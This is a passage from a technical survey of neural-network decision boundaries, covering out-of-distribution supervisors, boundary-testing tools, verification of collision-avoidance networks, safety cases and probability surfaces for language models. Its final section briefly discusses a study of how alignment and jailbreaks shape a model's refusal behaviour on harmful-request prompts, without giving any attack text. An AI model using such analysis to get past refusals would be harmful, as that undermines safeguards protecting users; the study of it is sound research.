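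More worryingly, AUROC varied by as much as 10% on Tiny ImageNet and 20% on SVHN among versions whose accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Poor tuning could explain this for ODIN and OpenMax, which have adjustable settings, but the highest-probability score has none, and its AUROC varied too. A plausible reason is that training constrains the outputs only near the training data, so they can shift elsewhere without affecting accuracy.

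For VGG16, random noise produced stronger activations than real photographs did, and the network was more confident about the noise. Versions with 85% to 92% accuracy did not have this problem. Henriksson and colleagues attribute it to overfitting, but it also affected the version most accurate on test images, so "late training" may be a better description. Either way, developers should retest the supervisor whenever they retrain the network, because neither accuracy nor training error would reveal the change.

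Which score works best also depends on the network. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared a broad set of scores on convolutional networks and vision transformers. Simple probability scores were best at detecting misclassified images on both. On convolutional networks, margin-based scores were best at detecting unfamiliar images that resembled the training data, but fDBD and similar scores became more competitive as the resemblance decreased. On transformers, the best scores for unfamiliar images were mostly those that measure how poorly the activations can be reconstructed from a few main directions in the training data.

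Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier relate this to neural collapse, the tendency of a well-trained network's activations for each class to cluster tightly around their mean, and of those means to line up with the weights of the last layer. Boundary-based scores worked better where the collapse was stronger. A simple model could use eight measurements of collapse to recommend a shortlist of scores for a new network, without any unfamiliar images. The shortlist reduced the gap to the ideal choice by 55% to 80% compared with always using the best single score. But this comparison favours the shortlist, because it is judged by its best member, which a user would still have to pick.

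Ferreira and colleagues consider the published results too contradictory to support firm conclusions about which methods work. They cite an earlier study in which several methods did poorly despite good results in the papers that introduced them.

### The supervisor's own boundary

A supervisor is itself a classifier with two classes, "accept" and "reject", so it has its own decision boundary, which can also be in the wrong place. *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2022) studies supervisors that record the lowest and highest activation of each neuron on the training data and accept any input whose activations all stay within these ranges. The accepted region is a box, or several boxes if the activations form groups.

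In their example with two neurons, one box contains five training points and runs from 0 to 1 for the first neuron and from 2 to 3 for the second. The supervisor accepts the corner (0, 2), although the nearest training points, (0.3, 2.6) and (0.6, 2.3), are both 0.67 away in a box only 1 unit wide. A box for 40 neurons has 2⁴⁰ corners, about a trillion, so the 60,000 training images of MNIST can occupy only a tiny fraction of them.

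To find the emptiest corners, Cheng and colleagues describe each neuron's activation with a few bits. With three bits, 000 means close to the minimum, 111 means close to the maximum, and 001 and 011 are the levels between. Each training image becomes a string of bits, and each corner is a string made only of 000 and 111 blocks. A binary decision diagram stores the set of corners without listing them individually. The method then removes every corner that is within a chosen number of bits of a training image.

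For MNIST, they took 1,000 of the remaining corners, drew ten points in each and ran the last part of the network on them. The network gave many of these points a high probability for one class. An input at one of these points would pass the supervisor and receive a confident answer with no training data to support it.

A tester also needs images that produce such activations. Starting from a training image x with class y, the method changes the pixels to minimise

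−λ·CE(f(x), y) + ‖h(x) − p‖,

where CE is the network's error on the correct class, h(x) the activations in the monitored layer, p a point in the corner and λ a constant that balances the two terms. The first term rewards a wrong answer and the second pulls the activations into the corner. In one case, this turned a correctly classified 1 into an image that the network read as a 4 and the supervisor accepted. The search often failed when the corners were small, and a failed search does not prove that no image leads there.

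Cheng and colleagues therefore also repair the network. They freeze the layers up to the monitored one, so that the boxes remain valid, and train the rest to give every class a probability of about 10% at the corner points. The retrained network did this at the 1,000 corners used in the repair, and its test accuracy stayed at 98.8%. But there are a trillion corners, and the results don't show whether the low confidence extends to the others.

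### Choosing a threshold for unknown threats

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a working system has to use one. Many papers choose the threshold at which the supervisor accepts 95% of ordinary inputs or correct outputs. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a threshold still works against unforeseen threats. The study combined three image datasets, two networks and four scores into 24 supervisors, and tested each against nine threats: three collections with new classes, three kinds of image degradation and three adversarial attacks.

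The supervisor's task was to reject wrong outputs and accept correct ones. For each threat, the researchers chose the threshold on one of four sets of images: ordinary images alone, ordinary images plus examples of that threat, ordinary images plus the other eight threats, or all of these together. They picked the threshold that maximised

√(share of wrong outputs rejected × share of correct outputs accepted).

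A supervisor that rejects everything scores zero on this measure because it lets no correct output through. F1, a more common measure, was tried first, but in 116 of 864 experiments it led to a threshold that rejected every input.

Supervisors worked best when their thresholds were chosen with examples of the actual threat, and did significantly worse without those examples. Published results that assume such examples therefore probably overstate how well a supervisor handles unexpected threats. Adding examples of the eight other threats did not make up for the missing one and, by the measure above, gave worse results than using ordinary images alone. In the case Dang and colleagues examined closely, the mixture of threats spread the scores of both correct and wrong outputs so widely that the best threshold for the mixture did not suit any single threat.

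For someone who does not know what to expect, the study recommends tuning on ordinary images with this measure. The resulting thresholds gave a better balance than the usual 95% rule, which raises fewer false alarms but misses more errors. The study ranks the methods across 216 cases but does not report how much better one is than another, so the practical difference is hard to judge.

The measure also gives missed errors and false alarms equal importance, which is rarely right. On a camera that takes 30 pictures a second, a false alarm rate of 5% would mean an average of 1.5 false alarms a second. Failing to detect a pedestrian could be fatal. Ferreira and colleagues suggest using a hazard analysis of the whole vehicle to find where an error by the network is dangerous, since the same mistake can be harmless or catastrophic depending on the car's speed and its distance from other vehicles.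 They knew of no supervisor built this way.

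## Testing safety-critical systems at the boundary

A supervisor deals with failures while a system is running, whereas boundary testing looks for them beforehand. The tester searches for pairs of similar inputs where the system behaves correctly on one and wrongly on the other, then judges whether the requirements allow the behaviour to change at that point.

Every system has a boundary where it switches from working to failing. Any car leaves its lane if the bend is tight enough, and any digit classifier makes mistakes if the digit is distorted enough. The tester needs to know whether the failure happens inside the validity domain, which is the set of inputs the system is required to handle. A car fails the test if it leaves its lane on an ordinary bend, but not if it does so only on bends too tight for a real road.

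The idea of a boundary also applies to systems that are not classifiers. A lane-keeping network outputs a steering angle, so it has no classes for a boundary to separate. The tester creates two classes by defining what counts as a failure, and the boundary then separates the situations the whole system handles from those in which it fails.

### DeepJanus

*Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) introduced DeepJanus, a tool that generates such pairs. Changing pixels directly tends to produce noisy or blurred pictures, so DeepJanus changes a description of the input instead. For a handwritten digit, the description is a set of smooth curves traced from the image, and moving one of their control points bends the pen stroke. For a lane-keeping system, the description is a road whose centre line runs smoothly through a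 series of control points. A driving simulator draws the road, and the network steers a car along it.

DeepJanus uses an evolutionary search, which repeatedly makes random changes to a population of candidates and keeps the best. Each candidate is a pair of inputs, m₁ and m₂. They start as two copies of an input that the system handles correctly, with a small change to one of them. Two scores determine which pairs survive. The search maximises the first,

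f₁ = sparseness − k·dist(m₁, m₂),

where sparseness is the pair's distance from the nearest pair already in an archive of results, and k is a constant (0.1 for digits and 0.01 for roads). This favours pairs that differ from earlier finds but whose two members are alike. In early runs without the sparseness term, the search covered only a tiny part of the boundary.

The search minimises the second score,

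f₂ = eval(m₁)·eval(m₂) if this product is positive, and −1 otherwise.

The value of eval is positive when the system behaves correctly and negative when it fails. For a digit, it is the network's probability for the correct class minus its highest probability for any other class. For a road, it is half the lane's width minus the car's greatest distance from the centre of the lane.

Suppose the two digits in a pair have values of 0.6 and 0.2, so f₂ is 0.12. Lowering the second value to 0.05 reduces f₂ to 0.03 and brings the pair closer to the boundary. Once the second value is negative, the network misclassifies that digit, f₂ becomes −1, and the pair can enter the archive. If the new pair closely resembles one already there, DeepJanus keeps the pair whose two digits are more alike.

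Riccio and Tonella tested a good and a poor version of two systems, a digit classifier and a lane-keeping network. The good classifier had an accuracy of 99.11%, and the poor one 84.34%. The poor lane-keeping network had trained on a single winding road, while the good one's training data included 30 more varied roads. A digit counted as valid if a person still recognised it as the original digit. A road counted as valid if its tightest bend had a radius of at least 47 feet, the minimum in US highway guidelines for the car's speed of 15 miles per hour.

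| System | Failing inputs checked | Valid | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, good network | 90 | 69 | 77% |
| Digits, poor network | 90 | 82 | 91% |
| Roads, good network | 142 | 1 | 0.7% |
| Roads, poor network | 229 | 56 | 24% |

The good system failed on only one valid road, whose tightest bend had a radius about 11 centimetres above the minimum. But the simulation tracks only the car's centre of mass, so a car with almost half its width outside the lane still counts as being in it.

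The result for digits is less reassuring, because people could still read 77% of the digits that the good network got wrong. By the test's own standard, this network has many faults despite its 99% accuracy. Riccio and Tonella point out that people were much less sure of these digits than of those the poor network got wrong. On a scale from −2 to 2, their average confidence in the valid digits was 0.46 for the good network and 1.52 for the poor one. But a single person's answer decided whether each image was valid.

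They also measured how far the failing inputs were from an easy reference, either a digit in a printed script or a straight road. The good networks' failures were only about 3% farther away than the poor networks', and for roads this difference was not statistically significant. So whether people could handle the input separated good from poor networks much better than distance did.

### Mimicry

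DeepJanus needs an editable description of the input, which nobody has for varied photographs like those in CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) instead uses StyleGAN, an image generator that produces a picture from several layers of numbers. The early layers control content such as shape and perspective, the middle ones texture, and the last ones mainly colour. Replacing a blue car's early layers with those of a white truck changes its shape, while replacing only the last layers mostly changes its colour.

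Their tool, Mimicry, searches for a boundary input in four steps:

1. Generate an image of the starting class and check that the classifier under test agrees.
2. Take the class with the second-highest probability as the target, and generate an example of it.
3. Mix the two images layer by layer, using w′ = κ·w₀ + (1 − κ)·w_g, where w₀ and w_g are the numbers for the starting image and the target image. Each layer has its own κ.
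4. Use an evolutionary search to find values of κ that make the two classes equally probable, while favouring mixtures unlike earlier ones.

Mimicry measures how close the two probabilities p₁ and p₂ are to a tie with |p₁ − p₂| / (p₁ + p₂). This is 0 at a tie and 0.33 for probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3. It is also 0 if both classes have a probability of 0.05 and a third has 0.9, although such an image is not on the boundary between the first two. It therefore matters that the starting class dropped out of the top two for at most 7% of Mimicry's images on any dataset.

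Weißl and colleagues tested five image classifiers of the same design, one each for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10 and ten animal classes from ImageNet. They compared Mimicry with DeepJanus on the first three datasets and with Sinvad on all five. Sinvad compresses an image with an autoencoder and adds random noise to the compressed version. With up to 15,000 queries to the classifier per image, Mimicry came closest to a tie on every dataset, although its lead over Sinvad on MNIST was not statistically significant. But Mimicry was much slower, taking about 80 seconds per small image, compared with 3 to 5 seconds for Sinvad.

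About 20 people per dataset then looked at ten images from each tool and selected every class they recognised. An image counted as valid if they recognised any class. The table gives percentages, and the last column shows how often people recognised the starting class or the target class in Mimicry's images.

| Images | Mimicry, valid | Sinvad, valid | DeepJanus, valid | Mimicry, starting or target class |
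|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 | 88.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.4 | 75.7 | 81.6 | 69.7 |
| SVHN | 86.5 | 67.3 | 79.0 | 56.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.3 | 58.9 | – | 55.9 |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 71.1 | 70.7 | – | 25.2 |

Mimicry's advantage in validity disappears on ImageNet, the dataset closest to real photographs. The CIFAR-10 classifier was also only 81% accurate, so it is unclear how many valid boundary images Mimicry would find for a more accurate one.

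### Why validity decides what a test is worth

If people clearly see a 5 in an image that a network puts on the boundary between 5 and 6, the boundary is in the wrong place and the tester has found a fault. If people can't decide either, the image is ambiguous and a tie is the right result. If the image shows nothing recognisable, no requirement applies to it. A tool can find thousands of boundary inputs without finding a fault, so testers learn little about the system from the number of inputs it finds.

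Validity rates also depend on how validity is defined. Weißl and colleagues count an image that began as a 5 and now looks like a 6 as valid, but Riccio and Tonella would not. The looser definition helps to show that a generator makes realistic images, but to establish a fault, the tester must know the correct label. On ImageNet, 71% of Mimicry's images were valid, but people recognised one of the two intended classes in only 25%. Many of the others might still expose errors, but someone would first have to decide what they show.

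By this stricter standard, DeepJanus sometimes does better than Mimicry. People still recognised the starting class in 69% of DeepJanus's MNIST images, compared with 46% of Mimicry's, and in 33% of its house numbers, compared with 24%. Mimicry did better on clothing, with 42% compared with 27% for DeepJanus.

Rules such as the minimum bend radius are cheaper than human judges and always produce the same result for the same road. But each rule covers only specific properties, so a road that meets the curvature limit could still be unrealistic in some other way. Some real roads may also have tighter bends than the limit allows.

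### Finding every input that leads to an advisory

Validity is easier to judge when the inputs are a few physical quantities, as in many control systems. With so few inputs, testers can sometimes compute the boundary instead of searching for points on it.

Aircraft collision avoidance is the standard example. The original software looks up advisories in a very large table, and researchers have trained small neural networks to replace the table on aircraft with limited memory. In one version, the inputs are the other aircraft's relative position, given by two numbers, and the angle between the two aircraft. The network outputs one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right or strong right.

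High accuracy does not guarantee that a safety-critical network is safe. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) worked out where each advisory is safe, checked their networks against these regions and found thousands of unsafe cases. In *Safe Deep Neural Networks*, Matoba (2024) describes a highly accurate network with islands of "strong right" advice inside the region for "weak right". A pilot crossing such an island would hear the advice ease and then become urgent again, although the danger was still falling.

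Testing on a grid can miss small islands and is imprecise near the boundary. Matoba divided each of the three inputs into 200 intervals, giving eight million cells. In 1% of these cells, the corners received different advisories. An analysis that follows an encounter through time has to allow for every advisory in such a cell, and this uncertainty grows with each time step.

Matoba instead computes the preimage of each advisory, the set of all inputs that lead to it. The method works backwards from the output, one layer at a time. At each ReLU layer it considers every combination of active and inactive neurons, because the network is linear within each combination. For the earlier one-input network, g(x) = 3x − 6 − 2·max(0, x − 3), the two cases that gave the exact margin also show that the preimage of scores of at least zero is x ≥ 2. With more inputs, each case gives a region with flat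 sides, and the preimage is the union of these regions.

The result is exact, so it includes every isolated region, but computing time rises very quickly with the number of neurons. On a simple problem with two inputs, networks with 8, 12 and 16 hidden neurons took 0.2, 2.9 and 53 seconds respectively. Matoba's map of the advisories covers a single angle of approach, for a network with 16 neurons that agrees with the original table about 96% of the time.

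*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives up exactness for speed. It computes an inner region where every input is certain to lead to the advisory, and an outer region that is certain to contain every input that does. The true boundary lies between the two. The method splits the input space into smaller pieces until the regions are tight enough.

The exact method took an average of 6,363 seconds on nine networks that advise pilots to climb or descend. Computing the inner region took 11 seconds and captured about 91% of the true preimage, while computing the outer region took 1 second and gave a region about 4% too large. For a larger controller with two layers of 256 neurons, computing an inner region that covered 75% of the preimage took almost ten minutes.

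These mathematical guarantees cover the network's output for a given input, but not errors in the measurements it receives or what the aircraft do after the advisory. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, accounted for what happens after the advisory by combining bounds on the network's output with limits on how the aircraft can move. They proved that some networks modelled on the real system were safe within those limits.

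### Estimating the boundary for a taxiing aircraft

Computing preimages is not practical for a network that takes camera images as input, because there are far too many possible inputs. Researchers at NASA and Boeing instead described the situation with a few physical quantities and estimated the boundary in terms of them. He, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, studied a network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a runway from camera images, so that a simple controller can steer the aircraft along the centre line.

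The SYSAI tool fits a statistical model that predicts how far the aircraft will stray from the centre line, given its starting position and heading. To concentrate simulator runs near the boundary, it chooses new starting points where the predicted deviation is close to the safety limit, runs them in a flight simulator and updates the model with the results.

The boundary depends on the chosen limit for distance from the centre line. The follow-up paper, *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022), reports that almost no runs stayed within 30 feet of the line, about half stayed within 40 feet and all stayed within 50. With the 40-foot limit, the system was satisfactory only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. The training images came from 9 a.m., and later in the day the wing cast a shadow on the runway.

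The researchers also placed a small black square on the camera image to imitate dirt or an insect on the lens. In most positions it had little effect, but near the horizon or the front wheel it could make the aircraft stray badly. He, Schumann and Yu used this map of sensitive positions to design a supervisor that responds to dirt there and ignores it elsewhere.

SYSAI gives an estimate without guarantees, because a small unsafe region could lie between the conditions tested in two simulator runs, and real cameras and runways may differ from simulated ones. Its advantage is that it tests the network, controller and aircraft together, and expresses the result in terms an operator can act on, such as time of day.

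### Learning a boundary between safe and unsafe waypoints

A network can also learn to predict a safety boundary during operation. Toufighi, Bui and colleagues (2024), in *Decision Boundary Learning For Safe Vision-based Navigation via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, did this for a wheeled indoor robot's waypoints, the short-term goals on the way to its destination. The training labels come from reachability analysis, which uses a map and a model of the robot's motion to compute every state from which the robot could not be sure of avoiding a collision under the worst disturbance allowed. A waypoint is labelled unsafe if the planned path to it enters one of these states.

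The network learns to predict the boundary from one camera image and the robot's speed, without a map. It outputs the coefficients of a formula for the boundary, which can then be drawn over the camera image for a human operator. The unsafe area grows at higher speeds, as it should.

In simulation, the network classified 85.7% of waypoints correctly. It recognised 91.2% of the unsafe ones and classified the rest, about one in eleven, as safe. An ordinary classifier with no explicit boundary recognised 93.8% of the unsafe waypoints, so the network with the visible boundary made slightly more of the errors that matter most. The tests on a real robot were only qualitative.

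The labels are reliable as long as the map, the motion model and the limits on disturbances are right. The network only approximates the labels, so it can be wrong even where they are right. Toufighi and colleagues leave safety guarantees to future work.

### Boundary evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to Riccio and Tonella, developers following ISO/PAS 21448, a 2019 specification for road vehicles, were expected to identify unsafe situations and show that these situations are sufficiently implausible. Aviation certification standards for machine learning were still under development in 2022, according to He, Schumann and Yu.

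Boundary testing is well suited to finding unsafe situations. It produces concrete failures that engineers can examine, and it can show how a system's operation should be limited. The taxiing results, for example, would support restricting that version of the system to late mornings with a clean lens.

Showing that unsafe situations are implausible is harder, because the boundary does not show how often they occur. The failure rate is

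Σ P(condition) × P(failure given that condition),

and boundary testing provides information only about the second factor. Suppose a taxiing system fails on 10% of morning runs and 90% of afternoon runs. It fails 10% of the time at an airport that uses it only in the morning, and 50% of the time at one that uses it equally in both periods, although the boundary is the same. Likewise, the 24% of valid roads among the poor lane-keeping system's failures does not mean that the car fails on 24% of real roads. The search was looking for failures and would have returned no others.

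Zhang and colleagues can prove that a network gives a required output on at least, say, 90% of a region's volume. This share equals the probability of that output only if all inputs in the region are equally likely, so the size of an unsafe region is not by itself a failure rate.

In an experiment by Matoba, a small network learned to balance a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The network chose the wrong push in some states where the correct one was obvious. These states made up 3% of the state space, but the network visited them often enough that such mistakes accounted for about 7% of its actions in simulation. The pole stayed up in all 1,000 trials despite these mistakes.

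Random tests under realistic conditions can estimate how often a system fails. If a failure has probability ε per test, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent tests is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. A 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a thousand tests therefore requires about 3,000 tests, while a failure that occurs once in a billion requires about three billion. Boundary testing may find such a rare failure in far fewer runs because it steers towards it, but it doesn't show how rare the failure is. A safety case therefore needs both kinds of test, along with data on the conditions the system will meet. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) aims for probabilistic guarantees and applies its methods to collision-avoidance networks.

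If a proof shows that no unsafe encounter can occur within certain limits, the safety case doesn't need to estimate how often each encounter within them happens. But it still has to show how often real encounters stay within those limits. When Julian and Kochenderfer relaxed their assumptions about how aircraft can move, some encounters became potentially unsafe again.

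## Defining and mapping the boundary of a language model

The decision boundary of a language model that writes free text is hard to define and to find. An image classifier's boundary is also hard to find, but it is easy to define.

A prompt is a sequence of tokens, so the smallest change is to add, remove or replace one of them. An image can change gradually until two logits are equal, but there may be no prompt at which two outputs tie exactly. Burfitt and colleagues' definition relies on arbitrarily small neighbourhoods, which doesn't help because a neighbourhood smaller than one token contains only the prompt itself. Researchers instead look for similar prompts with different outputs, or for prompts where two outputs almost tie.

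The outputs are a bigger obstacle. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens t₁, t₂ and so on:

P(y | x) = P(t₁ | x) · P(t₂ | x, t₁) · P(t₃ | x, t₁, t₂) · …

In *Decision Potential Surface*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025) treat every possible response as a class. A prompt belongs to the class of its most likely response, and the boundary is the set of prompts whose top two responses are equally likely. One Qwen3 model has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and handles sequences of up to 32,768 tokens, so the number of classes has about 170,000 digits.

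### Two answers and a grid

The simplest way to avoid this problem is to allow only two answers and ask about every point on a grid, as Mayne and colleagues did with their 1,600 houses. Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024) had already used such grids in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models* to study in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without further training. Their prompt listed 128 pairs of numbers, each with one of two labels such as "Foo" and "Bar", and asked for the label of a new pair. Repeating the question for each point of a 50 by 50 grid took 2,500 queries per map.

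The study compared six language models, from one with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-4o. A straight line could separate the two classes, and a support vector machine produced a smooth boundary between them. All six language models produced ragged boundaries, with isolated patches of one class inside the other's region.

Larger models were generally more accurate, and more examples raised accuracy, but neither made the boundary clearly smoother. The map for Llama 2 7B was still fragmented with 256 examples. The boundary also depended on details that should not matter. It moved when Zhao and colleagues shuffled the same 32 examples, and swapping the names of the labels flipped some predictions. Storing the model's weights in 4 bits instead of 8 changed answers mainly where the two labels were almost equally probable.

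Training Llama 3 8B on the 128 examples did not smooth its boundary, but training it on a thousand other classification tasks did, as long as this changed the attention layers or the input embeddings and not just the output layer. Even training on straight-line tasks alone gave smoother boundaries on curved tasks and on tasks with three or four classes. Adding examples at the grid points where the model was least certain also helped, and worked better than adding random ones. Those points need correct labels, which Zhao and colleagues got from a conventional classifier that had already learned the task.

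They judged smoothness by eye. Their extension to real text is also weaker than it looks, because they reduced each sentence to two coordinates and put only those in the prompt, so the model was again classifying pairs of numbers.

### Newer models

Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, ran a similar test on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, with 60 examples, a 20 by 20 grid and 20 two-dimensional tasks. They repeated each grid ten times, took a majority vote at every point, and compared the result with 252 versions of conventional classifiers. The closest match was a Gaussian process, which gives nearby points similar labels. It agreed with the model on 91.6% of grid points. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest example agreed on 91.0%. The best matches for Qwen3-235B were also methods based on distance. For text classification,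 *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) similarly finds that in-context learning resembles nearest-neighbour methods more than logistic regression.

This does not show that newer models have smoother boundaries. A nearest-example boundary can be ragged because it bends around individual examples, and a majority vote removes some random variation from the map.

The match also disappeared when the inputs had more than two numbers. Garnelo and Czarnecki turned two-dimensional data into tables with up to 64 columns, each a random mixture of the original two numbers. The extra columns added no information, and eight conventional classifiers did as well as before or better, but Claude Opus 4.6 quickly became less accurate as columns were added. On real tables with 16 or more columns, it usually did no better than always guessing the most common class, and none of the 252 classifiers agreed with it on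 more than 64.8% of predictions. A tidy two-dimensional map is therefore a poor guide to how the same model decides when it has to combine many features. The model had no tools in this test; with code execution, it could have run a conventional classifier.

A grid can also map what a model learned in training, with no examples in the prompt. A 2025 blog post, *how does a blind model see the earth*, tested many models on whether a given latitude and longitude was over land or water. At two degrees per point, a world map takes about 16,000 queries. The smallest Qwen 2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, labelled every point as land. A version with 7 billion parameters produced smooth blobs in place of continents, and much larger models produced recognisable coastlines. Size clearly helped, but further training could undo the benefit, since the coding version of one Qwen model produced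 a much worse map than the general version.

One reader objected that such maps underestimate models' knowledge, because GPT-4 had produced more geographical detail when asked to draw countries. A grid shows the boundary for one way of asking a question, and another question about the same subject may produce a different boundary.

### The decision potential surface

Liang and colleagues wanted a method for free text that did not restrict the model to two answers. They give each prompt x a number, the decision potential:

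Φ(x) = (log P(y₁ | x) − log P(y₂ | x))²,

where y₁ and y₂ are the two likeliest responses. The decision potential surface is the set of these values over all the prompts of interest.

Suppose the two most likely responses have log-probabilities of −1.2 and −1.5 (probabilities of 30% and 22%). The gap is 0.3, so Φ is 0.09. If the two were equally likely, Φ would be 0 and the prompt would be on the boundary. Liang and colleagues prove that the boundary is exactly the set of prompts where Φ is 0, a result that follows almost directly from the definition.

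Like a difference between logits, Φ is not a distance. A value of 0.09 doesn't show how many words someone would have to change before a different response became the most likely one.

Nobody can check every possible response to find the two most likely, so Liang and colleagues draw K responses from the model and use the two most likely in the sample. In the example, ten draws have at least an 89% chance of including both of the true top two, which makes the estimate exact, and twenty draws have a 99% chance.

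#### The error bound

Their main bound on the error of the estimate Φ_K states that, with probability at least 1 − δ − 2ε,

|Φ_K(x) − Φ(x)| ≤ 2R² · √(log(4/δ) / (2K)).

Here R is the difference between the highest and lowest log-probabilities in the sample, and the bound assumes that the true gap is no larger than R. ε is (1 − p)^K, where p is the probability of the most likely response in the sample. With R = 20, K = 2,500 and δ = 0.05, the bound on the error is about 24, which is far too loose to show whether a prompt's value is 0.09.

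The bound can also fail, because its proof applies Hoeffding's inequality, a result about averages, to the largest values in a sample. Suppose one response has a probability of 0.5, another has 0.001, and about 500 million others have a probability of one in a billion each. The true value of Φ is (log 500)², or 38.6. A sample of 100 responses has a 90% chance of missing the second most likely one. The estimate then uses a one-in-a-billion response in its place and comes to about 401. The error is therefore about 363 nine times out of ten, while the bound says it should be at most 119 with 95% probability.

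A second bound in the same paper is sound. If the sample contains the most likely response and at least one other response whose log-probability is within η of the true runner-up's, the error is at most η(2Δ + η), where Δ is the true gap. Such a sample is hard to draw when responses are long. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the most likely response from Llama 3.1 8B had an average probability of 5.86 × 10⁻¹³, although the average token had a probability of 0.967. A response with that probability appears about once in 1.7 trillion draws. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and recommend analysing long responses one token at a time or in short stretches.

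#### How well the estimate works in practice

To test the estimate on shorter responses, Liang and colleagues compared it with a reference from 20,000 samples. With 10,000 samples, 90% of estimates were within 64 of the reference. That is a large error, since a Φ of 64 means the most likely response is about 3,000 times as probable as the next. For five small models answering harmful requests, the average difference from a 2,500-sample reference was between 65 and 106 at 750 samples and almost zero at 1,000. Random sampling rarely produces such an abrupt drop at the same point for every model, so part of the drop may come from how the samples were drawn or reused.

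The sampling method can also miss the most likely complete response. At each step, the researchers kept only the most likely tokens that together reached 90% probability, a common technique called nucleus sampling. If a model starts its response with "Sure" 92% of the time, every sampled response will start with "Sure". The most likely complete response could still begin with "I" if the model has one fixed way of continuing from "I" and hundreds of ways of continuing from "Sure". Drawing more samples doesn't help, and the reference sample excludes the same responses.

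### Ties between two wordings

A low Φ means two responses have similar probabilities, but they may be two wordings of the same answer. Suppose "I can't help with that" has a log-probability of −1.2, "I cannot help with that" has −1.5, and every harmful response is below −20. Φ is then 0.09, so the prompt looks very close to the boundary even though the model is firmly refusing.

The opposite error is also possible. Suppose a model refuses 90% of the time, using 100 wordings with a probability of 0.9% each, and gives one particular harmful response the other 10% of the time. The harmful response is then the most likely single response, and Φ is 5.8. The surface therefore places the prompt well inside the harmful response's region, even though the model usually refuses.

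Liang and colleagues address the first problem by measuring the edit distance between the two most likely responses, which is the share of the text that must change to turn one into the other. It averaged 0.15 for prompts with Φ below 0.1, and 0.32 for all prompts with Φ below 10. They conclude that the two responses are rarely trivial variants of each other. But they describe the lowest values of Φ as the "highest-confidence regime" and the higher values as near the boundary, which reverses their own definition. By that definition, the two responses are most alike where they are closest to a tie, as expected if many of the ties are between different wordings of the same answer.

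Edit distance can't show whether two texts mean the same thing, because changing "can" to "can't" is a small edit that reverses the meaning. Liang and colleagues describe how to filter out near-duplicates, but note that removing the true runner-up this way defines a different surface.

### Temperature moves the boundary

People who run language models often change the temperature T, which divides every logit as it does in distillation. A low temperature makes the most likely tokens even more likely. Liang and colleagues claim that the order of the responses stays the same at every temperature, so the boundary doesn't move and Φ is just divided by T².

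This is true for a single token. In a longer response, the model rescales the probabilities at every step so that they add up to 1, and the scaling depends on the tokens already written. With α = 1/T, *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) writes the new probability as

P_T(y | x) = P(y | x)^α / (Z₁ · Z₂ · …),

where each Z is the sum, over every token that could come next at that step, of its probability raised to the power α. Two responses that begin differently can have different values of Z, so their order can change.

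For example, suppose every response has two tokens. The first is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, the second is C with probability 0.6 or D with probability 0.4. After B, it is C with probability 0.9 or D with probability 0.1.

| Response | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A C | 0.36 | 0.479 |
| A D | 0.24 | 0.213 |
| B C | 0.36 | 0.304 |
| B D | 0.04 | 0.004 |

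At T = 1, the responses "A C" and "B C" are equally likely, so Φ is 0 and the prompt is on the boundary. At T = 0.5, "A C" is clearly more likely and Φ is 0.21. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) explains that a low temperature favours tokens that are likely at the current step, without accounting for how concentrated the model's probabilities will be at later steps. Here it favours A, although the probabilities are more concentrated after B.

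The mistake does not affect Liang and colleagues' measurements, because they calculated all log-probabilities at temperature T = 1. But a model run at another temperature may have its boundary elsewhere.

### The alignment and unlearning case studies

Liang and colleagues used the surface to compare models before and after alignment, the training that makes a model follow instructions and decline harmful requests. They took prompts from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and sampled 2,500 responses to each. The surface was lower and flatter after alignment. They conclude that alignment creates broad regions of low values that "strongly favor refusal". They also conclude that jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a refusal, work on unaligned models by targeting high, narrow spikes.

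The low values do not support this conclusion, because they show only that the two most likely responses were nearly tied. Those responses could be two wordings of the same refusal, or a refusal and a harmful answer. Likewise, a spike shows that one response was much more likely than the others, but that response could be a refusal. The case study compares surfaces rather than refusal rates, so it does not distinguish these cases, but reading the top two responses to each prompt would.

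The other case study concerns unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. Liang and colleagues used two methods to make Llama 2 7B forget the text of a Harry Potter book. One, gradient ascent, adjusts the weights to increase the model's error on that text. Used alone, it left the surface jagged, with spikes in areas unrelated to the book. The damage was much smaller when training also included Wikipedia articles that the model was supposed to retain.

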